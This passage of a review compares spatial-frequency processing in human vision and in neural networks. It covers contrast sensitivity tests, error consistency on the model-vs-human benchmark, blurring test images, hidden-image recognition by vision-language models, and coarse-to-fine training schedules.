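*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measures reliance on the human channel differently, by computing adversarial perturbations for convolutional networks and analysing their frequencies. The perturbations had little power at the lowest frequencies and more towards the high end. Perturbations for networks that Shao and colleagues had guided with recordings from higher visual areas of the human brain had a larger share of their power between 28 and 56 cycles per image. People can't take this test, so the human band used for comparison came from another method.

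### Early claims about faint patterns

Detecting a faint pattern is a simpler task than naming an object. People's sensitivity to such patterns at different frequencies follows a hump-shaped curve, the contrast sensitivity function, and several researchers have looked for the same curve in networks. *Human perception in computer vision* (2017) measured how much a grating changed the average activity of the artificial neurons in one layer, compared with a blank picture. In one network's output layer, a grating at frequency 12 and 0.18 contrast produced about the same change as one at frequency 75 and full contrast. The paper presents the responses as a correlate of human contrast sensitivity.

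*Contrast Sensitivity Functions in Autoencoders* (2021) studied networks that learn to reconstruct pictures. Like people, the networks became most sensitive to middle frequencies for light-dark patterns and to low frequencies for coloured ones. But the deeper networks, which did the task better, had less human-like sensitivity curves than the shallower ones, so doing the task well doesn't by itself explain human-like sensitivity.

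In 2023, Akbarinia, Morgenstern and Gegenfurtner measured contrast sensitivity curves for more than 200 pretrained convolutional networks by training a classifier on top of each one to detect gratings of different contrasts. This method makes it hard to separate what the network represents from what the classifier learned. According to the summary in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025), human-like curves were more prominent in networks trained for low-level visual tasks.

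Training can give a network a sensitivity curve very different from the human one. In *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity for detecting some* (2019), a ResNet-18 trained to detect gratings in simulated camera noise came within 3% of an ideal observer's sensitivity, on average, at frequencies up to the limit of the sensor. A network trained on the detection task itself can therefore approach the limit set by the noise, and that limit need not resemble those of the human eye.

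### Faint patterns in foundation models

Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, avoided training a classifier. They tested the image encoders of foundation models, which are large models that developers pretrain once and then use for many tasks. An encoder turns a picture into a long list of numbers. Cai and colleagues gave each encoder a pattern and a plain grey picture of the same average brightness, and measured the angle between the two lists:

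S = (1/π) · arccos( F₁ · F₂ / (|F₁| |F₂|) )

where F₁ and F₂ are the lists for the two pictures. S is 0 if the lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Cai and colleagues also tried other measures, but chose this one because its results agreed best with the human data, which gives the encoders a slight advantage.

The patterns were either gratings that faded out towards the edges or noise limited to one frequency band, with frequencies from 0.5 to 32 cycles per degree. To use those units, Cai and colleagues had to assume a viewing distance for the models, equivalent to 60 pixels per degree. They acknowledge that this choice is arbitrary and that another value would shift a model's whole curve along the frequency axis.

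The human thresholds came from *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024), which combined measurements from 18 studies into one formula. At each of 20 frequencies, Cai and colleagues multiplied the human threshold contrast by each of ten factors between 0.5 and 2. They calculated the rank correlation between these factors and S over all 200 pictures. A correlation of 1 would mean that the encoder's response depends only on how far the contrast is above or below the human threshold, whatever the frequency.

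No encoder matched the human sensitivity curve. DINOv2 and the encoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, were most sensitive to middle frequencies, but Stable Diffusion's encoder lost far more sensitivity at low frequencies than people do. The sensitivity of OpenCLIP and SAM-2, a model that outlines objects, varied very irregularly from one frequency to the next.

In the supplement, Cai and colleagues used raw pixels in place of an encoder's list of numbers. Raw pixels involve no learning and respond to contrast in the same way at every frequency. The table shows their scores beside those of four encoders and ColorVideoVDP, a program for judging video quality that contains an explicit model of human vision. In the last column, lower is better.

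| System | Faint gratings | Faint noise | Grating hidden in noise | Error in matching contrasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 (version with registers) | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.26 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 (LAION-2B) | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| SAM ViT-L | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| ColorVideoVDP | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.26 |

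Of the 43 encoders in the full table, only 9 scored higher than raw pixels on faint grey gratings, and 17 did on faint noise. So for most encoders, training on photographs produced responses to faint gratings that were less like human responses than those from raw pixels. But the test is hard, and even ColorVideoVDP scored only 0.55 on gratings, slightly below the best encoder.

The models matched people more closely on patterns well above threshold. A grating is harder for people to detect when it lies on top of another pattern, and the stronger that pattern, the more contrast the grating needs. This effect is also called masking, but here the task is to detect a grating, not to name an object. All eight versions of DINOv2 matched this behaviour more closely than raw pixels did, whether the background was a grating of the same frequency or noise. Cai and colleagues suggest that models can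 learn this from photographs because overlapping patterns are common there, while barely visible patterns on plain backgrounds are rare.

The last column concerns contrast constancy. People judge the contrast of easily visible gratings almost correctly at any frequency, although their sensitivity to faint gratings varies greatly with frequency. Cai and colleagues count DINOv2's good results here as an invariance acquired through training. The raw-pixel baseline undermines this reading, because raw pixels represent all frequencies equally without any training, and only one of the 43 encoders had a lower error than this baseline.

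Programs that rate image quality are meant to predict what people notice. *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* applied similar tests to 34 of them. Four that compare pictures by their features in a neural network, including LPIPS and DISTS, were most sensitive to middle frequencies, but not the same ones that people are most sensitive to.

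Some of the disagreement in this field comes from the choice of measurement. For example, *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* plots the size of the last layer's response across frequencies, using noise patterns that all have the same low contrast. A human curve shows the contrast needed at each frequency to produce a fixed response. The two curves agree only if the network's response grows with contrast in the same way at every frequency.

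### Asking a language model whether it sees a pattern

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues instead questioned eight multimodal language models in words, as an experimenter would question a person. These models accept pictures and text and answer in text. Each picture was 256 pixels wide and contained noise limited to one frequency band, at one of 160 contrasts from 0 to 0.8. A typical yes-or-no question was "Is there a pattern on the image?" The threshold was the contrast at which the model answered yes half the time.

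They used 25 wordings of the question and ten noise pictures for each combination of wording, frequency and contrast. One wording was the plain question above, nine replaced "pattern" with another noun, such as "structure", "design" or "motif", ten added an adjective, such as "visible" or "noticeable", and five changed the word order. The table compares each model's curve, averaged over the wordings, with a standard human curve. The correlation measures how well the two curves match in shape, while the error also includes differences in height.

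| Model | Correlation with the human curve | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 0.86 | 131.6 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 0.84 | 131.6 |
| Magma 8B | 0.76 | 131.2 |
| InternVL2.5 4B | 0.69 | 125.2 |
| InternVL3 2B | 0.59 | 125.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.54 | 109.8 |
| InternVL3 8B | 0.37 | 126.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.31 | 130.6 |

The two models whose curves were closest in shape to the human curve also had the largest errors. A model that never detected anything would have a sensitivity of zero, and its error would equal the typical height of the human curve. Four models have errors between 130.6 and 131.6, so their sensitivity is probably close to zero and they need far more contrast than people do. Larger models did not consistently do better, since the smaller Qwen model matched the human shape much better than the larger one.

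The models' answers to the same pictures changed with the wording of the question. The InternVL2.5 models were the least stable, and LLaVA-1.5 was among the most stable. A high correlation for InternVL2.5 8B therefore describes an average over questions that the model answered rather differently. Some of the questions do differ in meaning. Every picture above zero contrast contained noise, so the answer to "Is there a noise on the image?" is obviously yes for those pictures, but a person might reasonably say that random noise contains no design or motif.

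The yes-or-no format also makes a model that tends to answer yes appear sensitive, and one that answers yes to a blank picture appear extremely sensitive. A two-interval test like Legge's avoids this problem. The formula that Hernández-Cámara and colleagues fitted to the answers assumes that a model never answers yes at zero contrast, so the thresholds depend on both how visible a pattern is to the model and how readily the model answers yes.

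Rounding in the images may also have limited the models. Ordinary image files store brightness in 256 steps, which are often larger than the faintest contrast people can detect, so Cai and colleagues gave their encoders unrounded values. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues describe no such adjustment. If they used rounded images, the faintest patterns would have disappeared before reaching the model.

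They also tested whether sensitivity to faint patterns predicts which frequencies matter for recognition. Two InternVL3 models classified photographs from ten ImageNet categories after the researchers removed one frequency band or added noise to it, changing the pixels by the same overall amount each time. The noise was random, not computed to mislead the model, although they call it adversarial. Both models lost the most accuracy at the frequencies where their sensitivity to faint patterns peaked. However, this result comes from two models of one family, and no people took the test.

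### Opposite differences at low frequencies

People and networks differ on coarse patterns in both kinds of test, but in opposite directions. The multimodal language models were mostly less sensitive than people to faint coarse patterns. In the object-naming test, coarse noise disrupted the older networks but left people unaffected. In a picture 3.7 degrees wide, noise at 14 cycles per image is about 4 cycles per degree, close to where human contrast sensitivity is highest. People must have seen this noise very clearly, but they still recognised the objects. ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 50% at less than half the noise strength that people withstood in that band.

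The limits of the eye could explain much of the difference for fine patterns. Some language models were more sensitive than people at high frequencies, and the older networks did worse with fine noise that people may not have been able to see. A network given pictures blurred to match the eye's limits might behave more like a person in both tests. But that blur would barely affect noise at 14 cycles per image, so the eye's limits could not explain why people, unlike the older networks, can ignore coarse noise.

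## Does filtering the test images make models err as people do?

Two observers can be equally accurate but fail on different pictures. If a person misses the noisy dogs and a model misses the dogs with inverted colours, they probably recognise dogs in different ways, but their accuracy won't show it. Error consistency measures how much two observers' errors overlap. Blurring the test pictures makes many models more like people on this measure, and researchers disagree about why.

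### Counting shared errors

Two accurate observers agree on most pictures whatever they do, so raw agreement says little. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann corrected for this in *Beyond accuracy* (2020) with Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for comparing two raters:

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

Here p_obs is the share of pictures on which both observers are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and their errors are independent, chance alone produces an agreement of

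p_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

A κ of 1 means that the observers get exactly the same images right and wrong, and 0 means that they agree no more often than expected by chance. Two wrong answers count as agreement even if the labels differ.

For example, suppose two observers each get 80 out of 100 pictures right. By chance, both would be right on 64 and both wrong on 4, which is 68% agreement. If they are actually both right on 70 and both wrong on 10, they agree on 80%, and κ = (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375. Half of each observer's errors are on pictures that the other also gets wrong.

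The correction does not remove every effect of accuracy. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 pictures right and a person gets 80. Even if the person misses all five pictures that the model misses, the two disagree on 15 pictures, and κ is only (0.85 − 0.77)/(1 − 0.77) = 0.35. A model can therefore score low because it makes fewer errors than the person. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) concludes that differences in accuracy explain at least part of the low error consistency that earlier work found between people and networks.

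### The model-vs-human benchmark

Most of these comparisons use model-vs-human, a benchmark that Geirhos and colleagues published in 2021. It has 17 datasets of pictures from 16 everyday categories. Twelve contain distorted photographs, such as ones with added noise or inverted colours, usually at several strengths of distortion. The other five contain sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, stylised pictures and the cue-conflict pictures used to measure shape bias.

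As in the original cue-conflict test, people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern meant to limit further processing in the visual cortex, and then chose a category. The pictures were 3 degrees wide. The benchmark reports accuracy over all 17 datasets, shape bias and error consistency (κ). It calculates κ separately for each person and each distortion strength, then averages over people, strengths and datasets. The average κ between two people is 0.43, so people often fail on different pictures too.

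### Imagen and its small pictures

In 2023, Jaini and colleagues found that the most human-like model on this benchmark was Imagen, which generates pictures from text. It can classify a picture by adding noise to it, trying to remove the noise under each candidate label, and choosing the label that works best. Imagen had an error consistency of 0.31 and a shape bias of 99%. Jaini and colleagues suggested that it might resemble people because it had learned to produce pictures, or because it had been trained with noise. The first explanation bears on an old debate about whether people also see by predicting what they should see.

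Wolff and colleagues proposed a simpler cause. Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 × 64 pixels before processing it, which leaves at most 32 cycles across the picture's width. They tested the effect of this on OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, which has no generative component, and did not retrain it. In one version they shrank the test pictures to 64 pixels and enlarged them again, and in another they applied a Gaussian blur.

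| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
| ViT-22B | 0.26 | 87% | 80% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, unfiltered pictures | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, shrunk to 64 pixels and enlarged | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred (σ = 2.5 pixels) | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |
| OpenCLIP, learned filter | 0.38 | 95% | 73% |

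The blur halved the gap that Imagen had left between models and people, from 0.12 to 0.06. The gains appeared across all distortion types. Stronger blur kept raising shape bias, but error consistency peaked and then fell.

The same pattern appeared in most of the other models Wolff and colleagues tested, including ResNet-101 and several sizes of vision transformer. It was strongest in OpenCLIP models with 14-pixel patches and weaker in those with 32-pixel patches, perhaps because smaller patches make a model more likely to use fine texture. High-pass filters had the opposite effect. Accuracy fell sharply, and error consistency was low.

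These results show that a model can reach Imagen's error consistency without a generative objective, though the objective may still have contributed to Imagen's result. OpenCLIP's error consistency started only 0.03 below Imagen's, so there was little difference to explain, and shrinking the pictures still left OpenCLIP's shape bias 8 points below Imagen's. A more direct test would compare generative and ordinary classifiers that receive pictures of the same size and learn from the same data.

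The training noise could also have mattered. Jaini and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with the kind of noise used to train Imagen, which raised its shape bias to 78%. Wolff and colleagues got 80% from an ordinary ResNet-101 just by blurring the test images (σ = 3). Training noise may work like blur, because it hides fine detail first and so makes the network rely more on coarse structure.

### Looking for the best filter

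A Gaussian blur has only one adjustable number, so Wolff and colleagues also used an optimisation program to design a filter for OpenCLIP. The filter had 112 × 112 = 12,544 adjustable values, each setting how much of certain frequencies to keep. Each picture had a target of "right" or "wrong", chosen to match the human answers as closely as possible. The program adjusted the filter to favour the correct label if the target was "right", and the incorrect label that the model already rated most likely if the target was "wrong".

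The result was a low-pass filter with an error consistency of 0.38. Wolff and colleagues conclude that low-pass filters are probably optimal. But they fitted the filter to all the available pictures, fewer than 12,000, and scored it on the same pictures and human answers, so 0.38 is probably too high for new pictures. To limit overfitting, they smoothed the filter and penalised large values. The penalty also pushes the filter towards zero at any frequency that hardly affects the result, even if keeping that frequency would do no harm.

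The learned filter gained only 0.01 over the blur, even though it had thousands more adjustable values and was tested on its own training data. No smooth filter is likely to do much better than a simple blur for this model and benchmark.

### Does the blur imitate the human eye?

Wolff and colleagues attribute the improvement to the human contrast sensitivity function. At short exposures, people are relatively less sensitive to high frequencies, so a blurred picture may be closer to what reaches the visual cortex. To test this, they adapted Kelly's formula for sensitivity to moving gratings so that it described a 200-millisecond flash. The Gaussian blur that best fitted the resulting curve had a σ of about 2.5 pixels, the same as the blur that gave the highest error consistency. When they used the sensitivity curve itself as a filter, OpenCLIP's error consistency was 0.365, statistically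 indistinguishable from its result with the best blur.

The agreement between the two widths is weaker evidence than it seems, because the fit mostly compares the two curves at very coarse scales and barely tests fine detail. Wolff and colleagues weighted each frequency by 1/f² when judging the fit, to match the power of natural images. Over their range of 0.33 to 42.6 cycles per degree, this puts two thirds of the weight below 1 cycle per degree (3 cycles per image) and less than 3% above 28 cycles per image. However, they report that the result does not depend on the exact exponent.

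A sensitivity curve also describes patterns that are barely visible. Because of contrast constancy, a full-contrast photograph shouldn't look to people as if this filter had removed most of its detail.

The short exposure cannot explain such a strong blur either. With σ = 2.5 pixels in a 224-pixel image, the blur reduces amplitude to half at 17 cycles per image and to 4% at 36, which is 12 cycles per degree in these experiments. Legge found a much smaller loss at that frequency, a 2.5-fold drop in sensitivity, even with exposures of 100 milliseconds, half as long as the benchmark's. The blur also removes most of the band that people use in the masking test.

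If the blur does imitate the eye, a weaker blur should work best when people see the pictures for longer. Wolff and colleagues did not test this, because people given more time make fewer errors, and a larger share of those errors comes from lapses of attention. Their eyes also begin to move around the picture. Changing the size of the pictures would avoid these problems. If the pictures covered 6 degrees instead of 3, every frequency in cycles per degree would halve, and the best σ in pixels should halve as well.

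### Matching human accuracy

Blur also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the human average. Matching human accuracy could by itself raise error consistency, because κ can only reach 1 when two observers are equally accurate. Wolff and colleagues found that OpenCLIP models' error consistency tended to be highest when they were about as accurate as people.

A rough calculation with the averages suggests that this is only part of the explanation. For accuracies of 78% and 72%, the highest possible κ is 0.84. OpenCLIP's score of 0.28 is a third of that maximum, so keeping the same proportion at equal accuracy would raise it to 0.33, not 0.37. The calculation could underestimate the effect, since the benchmark computes κ separately for each distortion strength and accuracy may differ much more at some strengths. Imagen's accuracy of 71% is close to the human average, but its error consistency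 is only 0.31. A useful control would be to lower OpenCLIP's accuracy to 72% by some means other than removing fine detail and measure how much its error consistency rises.

### The limit of the benchmark

Accuracy and error consistency conflict, so no model can have a perfect score on both. Wolff and colleagues calculated the Pareto frontier, the set of best possible combinations, where neither score can improve unless the other falls.

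For a model with accuracy p and a person with accuracy q, let r be the share of pictures that both get right. Kappa then becomes

κ = 2(r − pq) / (p + q − 2pq).

In the example above, p = q = 0.8 and r = 0.7, which again gives 0.12/0.32 = 0.375. Once p is fixed, the denominator doesn't depend on which pictures the model gets right. The best strategy is therefore to be right on the pictures that add most to the sum of r over people, with a suitable weight for each person. These are roughly the pictures that most people recognised. Wolff and colleagues ranked the pictures by this contribution, tried every possible number of correct answers, and combined the results over the 46 distortion conditions.

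The maximum error consistency is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%. Error consistency approaches 0 as accuracy approaches 100%, because a model that makes no errors can't make the same errors as people.

The maximum is well above the 0.43 between people because an ideal model can avoid the errors that only one person makes. Suppose three people each miss the same 10 pictures out of 100, plus 10 others that nobody else misses. Any two of them have a κ of 0.375, as before. A model that misses only the 10 shared pictures agrees with each person on 90, so its κ with each of them is (0.90 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74) = 0.62. This model is also more accurate than any of the three. A machine could reach superhuman accuracy by making fewer careless mistakes, although Wolff and colleagues argue that it must use features that people don't use.

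The frontier shows that scores well above 0.38 are possible on the benchmark. It doesn't show how far above 0.38 a real model could score, because the ideal observer in the calculation is given every person's answers in advance and never uses the images.

### Pictures that models see only when they shrink

Filtering can also reveal things that a model otherwise misses. Image generators can hide a word or a silhouette in a scene by making the scene's light and dark areas follow the hidden shape. A picture of a street market, for example, might spell out a word when someone looks at it from across the room. These pictures resemble the hybrids of Schyns and Oliva.

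Li, Cai and Wang (2025), in *SemVink*, made 112 such pictures, half with hidden text and half with hidden objects. They made the hidden shape strong enough for people to see, but not so strong that it obviously distorted the scene. They asked eleven vision-language models, including o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, what each picture contained and whether anything was hidden in it. None got more than 5.4% right on either text or objects. Asking the models to imagine zooming out hardly helped, and even when the question named the hidden content, no model confirmed it was there more than 10.7% of the time.

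When Li and colleagues shrank the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels, the models recognised 91 to 100% of them. The evidence for that range is thin, because they compared sizes using only five models and one picture, which contained the words "New York". Most attempts to imitate squinting by changing brightness and contrast failed.

Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SMSP*, tested newer models on digits, letters and Chinese characters hidden in AI-generated scenes or in textures such as gratings or random noise. Their remedy gives the model the original picture and three low-pass filtered, shrunken copies. For pictures 1,000 pixels wide, the copies keep only frequencies up to about 6, 12 and 25 cycles per image.

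| Observer | Hidden in texture | Hidden in a scene | Hidden in a scene, with filtered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 20.0% | 4.4% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 16.7% | 3.8% | 77.2% |
| GLM-4.5V | 28.5% | 4.9% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 5.2% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.3% | 3.3% | 50.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.5% | 41.9% |
| People (10 participants) | 99.5% | 99.0% | |

The models read the same characters with 88 to 98% accuracy on a plain background. When the characters were hidden in textures, most models failed more often as the characters got larger. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, recognised 74% of the small characters, 17% of the medium ones and 2% of the large ones. This fits a difficulty with coarse structure, since enlarging a character lowers its frequencies in cycles per image.

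Filtering helps only partly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL 7B in *ControlTrace* on 6,000 pictures with hidden outlines and four-letter strings. Shrinking the pictures to 40 pixels raised accuracy from 6% to 19% on outlines and from 3% to 54% on strings. Accuracy on shrunken pictures fell by 35 percentage points when anagrams replaced real words, so part of the success with strings came from guessing familiar words.

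The result also depended on how strongly the generator had imposed the hidden shape. At the weakest of three settings, shrinking revealed only 3% of the outlines and 9% of the strings. But people may do badly there too, since Li and colleagues judged hidden content to be imperceptible to people even at a stronger setting. At the strongest of the three, the model still missed 63% of the outlines. The result also depends on the model. In *Now You See the Hate*, Chen and Soydaner (2026) repeated the test from *SemVink* with the small Qwen2-VL 2B, which recognised just 2.7% of the hidden content after shrinking.

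### Blur or size?

Shrinking a picture removes fine detail, but it also makes the hidden word smaller. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tried to separate the two effects with 150 pictures of hidden text. Accuracy rose when they shrank the pictures, but performance got worse when they shrank the pictures and then enlarged them again, which leaves only the blur. That would count against an explanation based only on frequency. However, all 15 models in their main test scored 0% on their first attempt at the intact pictures, so it is unclear how blur could have made them worse.

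Tu and colleagues found that filtering and shrinking both help. With Qwen3-VL 8B, the full method recognised 77% of the large hidden characters. Accuracy was 43% with filtering but no shrinking, and 32% with shrinking but no separate filter. Shrinking may help because a vision transformer starts from small patches. If a letter fills the picture, one stroke can span many patches that each contain mostly scenery. After shrinking, the stroke fits into a few patches.

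The failure seems to arise in the part of the model that processes the picture, not the part that reasons in words. When Gao and colleagues retrained only the vision encoder of Qwen2.5-VL 7B on hidden text, the model recognised 87% on the first attempt. When they retrained only the language part, it still recognised 0%. The improvement did not carry over to tasks with a different visual style, so the encoder had probably learned the look of these particular pictures.

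People have an advantage in these tests because they can change how they view the pictures, while the models receive a single fixed view. Tu and colleagues' participants also noticed the background first, and then squinted or moved away from the screen, which in effect filtered the pictures. The participants' 99% score therefore doesn't mean that people see the coarse content at a glance. A fairer comparison would fix people's viewing distance and time, or let the models shrink the pictures themselves.

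Filtering every picture a model receives would not help either. When Tu and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL 8B only the filtered copies of each picture, its accuracy on MMStar, an ordinary test of questions about pictures, fell from 68% to 26%.

GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are the most recent leading models with published results on hidden pictures. There seem to be no published results for their successors, so it is unknown whether the newest models still fail. Increasing model size alone did not solve the problem, since the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL did hardly better than the 8-billion-parameter version on the unfiltered pictures.

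## Do networks have a counterpart to coarse-to-fine recognition?

"Coarse first" can describe three different processes. Within a glance, a person may register the broad layout of a scene a fraction of a second before its detail. Over the first years of life, infants go from seeing only blurred, faint patterns to seeing sharply. During training, a network may learn to use low frequencies before high ones. Avberšek, Zeman and Op de Beeck (2021), in *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency*, call the similarity between infant development and perception within a glance striking, and Wolff and colleagues mention all three processes within a few lines. However, connections change during both infancy and training, whereas within a glance the brain's connections stay practically the same while the signal passing through them changes.

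### Giving a network a time course

Most image classifiers are feedforward, meaning each layer runs once and passes its result to the next. The network receives all of an image's spatial frequencies at once, so it never has the coarse structure without the detail.

The order of a network's layers does not correspond to the coarse-to-fine order of human recognition over time. If anything, convolutional networks go from small patches of the picture to large ones. With three-pixel kernels and no shrinking between layers, a unit in layer k depends on a patch 2k + 1 pixels wide. A grating with 6 cycles across a 224-pixel picture repeats every 37 pixels, so a unit's patch would not contain a full cycle until layer 18. Real networks shrink the picture along the way and reach that patch size in fewer layers, but their first layers still work on small patches. Transformers can combine distant patches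 from the first layer, but this doesn't mean they process coarse structure first.

There are several ways to give a network a time course. An early-exit network has extra classifiers on its middle layers and stops when one of them is confident enough, so the number of layers it runs can serve as a reaction time. A scale-by-scale network analyses a small copy of the picture before a larger one. A recurrent network runs the same layers repeatedly and carries its activity from one step to the next:

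hₜ = F(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the picture at step t, hₜ is the network's activity, and F depends on the weights. If connections also run from later layers back to earlier ones, the network has feedback, as in Bar's model of the frontal cortex.

The formula makes the three coarse-to-fine claims precise for networks. The arrival claim is that xₜ starts out blurred and sharpens over the steps, which a designer can build in. The use claim is that the network's early outputs depend on low frequencies even when xₜ is sharp from the start. An experimenter could test this by showing the network a hybrid image and recording which of the two scenes its output matches after each step. The guidance claim is that the coarse information already in hₜ₋₁ changes how the network responds to detail. An experimenter could test this by first showing a coarse view of an unrelated object and checking whether recognition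 gets worse.

Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, tested the recurrent network CORnet-S but did not examine its time course. They compared it with a shallow feedforward network that had the same number of layers, and with a deeper one that performed as many operations as CORnet-S does over all its steps. After training on blurred pictures, CORnet-S and the deeper network had almost the same shape bias and resistance to image degradation. Jang and Tong found no additional advantage for recurrence.

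This is not very surprising, because a recurrent network that always runs the same number of steps is equivalent to a deeper feedforward network that reuses its weights. CORnet-S also has recurrence only within its layers, with no feedback from later layers to earlier ones. None of the measures shows whether its early steps relied on coarse structure.

Comparing networks with people would also require human data on which frequencies people use at different moments. Avberšek and colleagues showed people pictures for 150 milliseconds and the model-vs-human benchmark used 200 milliseconds, but neither varied the exposure time. The videos that Wiesmann and colleagues made for people, in which random frequencies fade in and out, would be a better test. A recurrent network could receive the same frames as its input xₜ, and the same scoring formula would show which frequencies helped it at each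 step.

### Why blurred early vision might be useful

Newborns see very little detail. *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* (Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr, 2023) cites measurements of contrast sensitivity 50 times lower at three months than in adulthood. Acuity approaches adult levels between 6 and 12 months and keeps improving until about age three.

Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues (2018), in *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, proposed that this blurred start is useful. Their human evidence comes from children born with cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye. After treatment, these children have lasting difficulty judging a face by the arrangement of its features (configural face analysis). Vogelsang and colleagues suggest that this is because the children's first useful vision was too sharp, whereas the usual explanation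 is that they missed a critical period for learning about faces. The children's eyes had matured behind the cataracts, so they skipped the stage in which blur forces the brain to combine information over large areas.

To test the idea, Vogelsang and colleagues trained a convolutional network to recognise faces from sharp pictures, blurred pictures, or one followed by the other. Starting with blurred pictures produced larger receptive fields, the areas of the picture that the network's units respond to. It also improved performance and helped the network generalise across resolutions.

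Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019) objected that the test favoured the blurred start, because a network tested at several resolutions benefits from having trained at several, whatever their order. With the same network and data but a modified method, they found no advantage for low initial acuity. They also tested whether larger receptive fields could explain the face impairments, and again found no advantage.

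The face impairments in children treated for cataracts have two other possible explanations. These children missed months or years of ordinary visual experience, not just the blurred stage, and their sight doesn't become fully sharp. According to *Development of pattern vision following early*, even blindness lasting only from birth to six months leaves contrast sensitivity deficient at high spatial frequencies, with no improvement after the age of seven.

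Blur can also make faces harder to learn. The Ophthalmologist's *What simulated cataracts reveal about how patients learn faces* describes an experiment in which people learning new faces through simulated cataracts needed three times as many training blocks. Clear vision later did not make up for the poor start. These people already had mature visual systems, so the result doesn't contradict the claim about infants.

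### What remains when the sharp pictures arrive

Avberšek and colleagues studied the same question with objects instead of faces. They trained MobileNet, a compact convolutional network, on ImageNet in three ways. They trained one version only on unfiltered pictures. They trained a "gradual" version first on pictures with frequencies up to about 6 cycles per image, then 18, 30 and 48, and finally on unfiltered ones. A "mixed" version followed the same sequence, but from the second stage on, half of its pictures came from the earlier, blurrier sets.

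The gradual network learned to recognise the coarsest pictures in the first stage. Its accuracy on them dropped to 0% as soon as the next stage began, although the new pictures still contained the same low frequencies. The table compares the other two networks at the end of training, with 1,000 possible labels.

| Frequencies in the test pictures | Unfiltered training | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|
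| Up to 6 cycles per image | 0% | 32% |
| Up to 18 | 21% | 48% |
| Up to 30 | 36% | 50% |
| Up to 48 | 48% | 51% |
| All | 60% | 51% |

The paper's abstract attributes the rise from 0% to 32% to coarse-to-fine training. But the network trained on a purely coarse-to-fine schedule lost this ability, and only the one that continued to train on blurred pictures retained it. Continuing to train on blurred pictures also lowered that network's accuracy on unfiltered pictures by nine percentage points. No network was trained on a constant mixture from the start, so the experiment cannot show that the order helped.

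Avberšek and colleagues suggest that the gradual network suppressed coarse information once detail made it redundant. MobileNet's batch normalisation may also have contributed to the speed of the drop. It relies on averages from recent training pictures, and averages from sharper pictures may have fitted the coarsest ones badly.

Twenty-eight people also took a version of the test with ten categories. They had not practised on filtered pictures, but they recognised the coarsest ones almost three times as often as the network with unfiltered training. The mixed network scored about ten percentage points higher than they did. With frequencies up to 18 cycles per image, people did almost as well as with the full picture. So they can recognise pictures with very little of the band from 28 to 56 cycles per image, where noise disturbs them most.

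Jang and Tong report the same kind of forgetting in their earlier work, where networks trained on blurry and then clear pictures could recognise blurry objects at first but soon lost the ability. Jinsi and colleagues add that with faces, the network stayed resistant to blur. A plausible reason is that coarse structure remains useful for telling sharp faces apart, so later training does not remove it. This would explain why the proposal by Vogelsang and colleagues looked better with faces than with objects.

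Infants also see many faces when their vision is poorest. *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* summarises recordings from infants' head-mounted cameras. Before three months, faces were in view for more than 15 minutes of every hour, usually within 2 feet (60 cm). Near the first birthday, the figure was about 6 minutes. At 60 cm, a face 15 cm wide covers about 14 degrees. An infant with an acuity 30 times worse than an adult's could resolve about 1 cycle per degree, or 14 cycles across the face. That is close to the top of the band that adults use for faces, although the infant would need high contrast to see detail this close to its acuity limit. Schedules that blur pictures of random objects do not reproduce this combination of poor acuity and frequent, close faces.

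### A lasting gain, but only without colour

Jinsi and colleagues tested whether early blur helps a network learn categories better, rather than whether the network can still recognise blurred pictures afterwards. They trained ResNet-50 on ecoset, a collection of photographs in 565 everyday categories such as "dog" and "car". The blur began at σ = 5 pixels and fell to zero over the first 50 epochs (passes through the training images). They ran each version ten times.

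With grey pictures, the networks that started training on blurred images became more accurate than those that never saw blur, and the gain lasted after the blur was removed. It also persisted when the networks trained further on sharp ImageNet pictures, including for narrow categories that depend on fine detail. Blur made little difference with colour pictures. The effect was also less apparent when Jinsi and colleagues used a learning-rate scheduler, a common tool that adjusts the size of the training steps.

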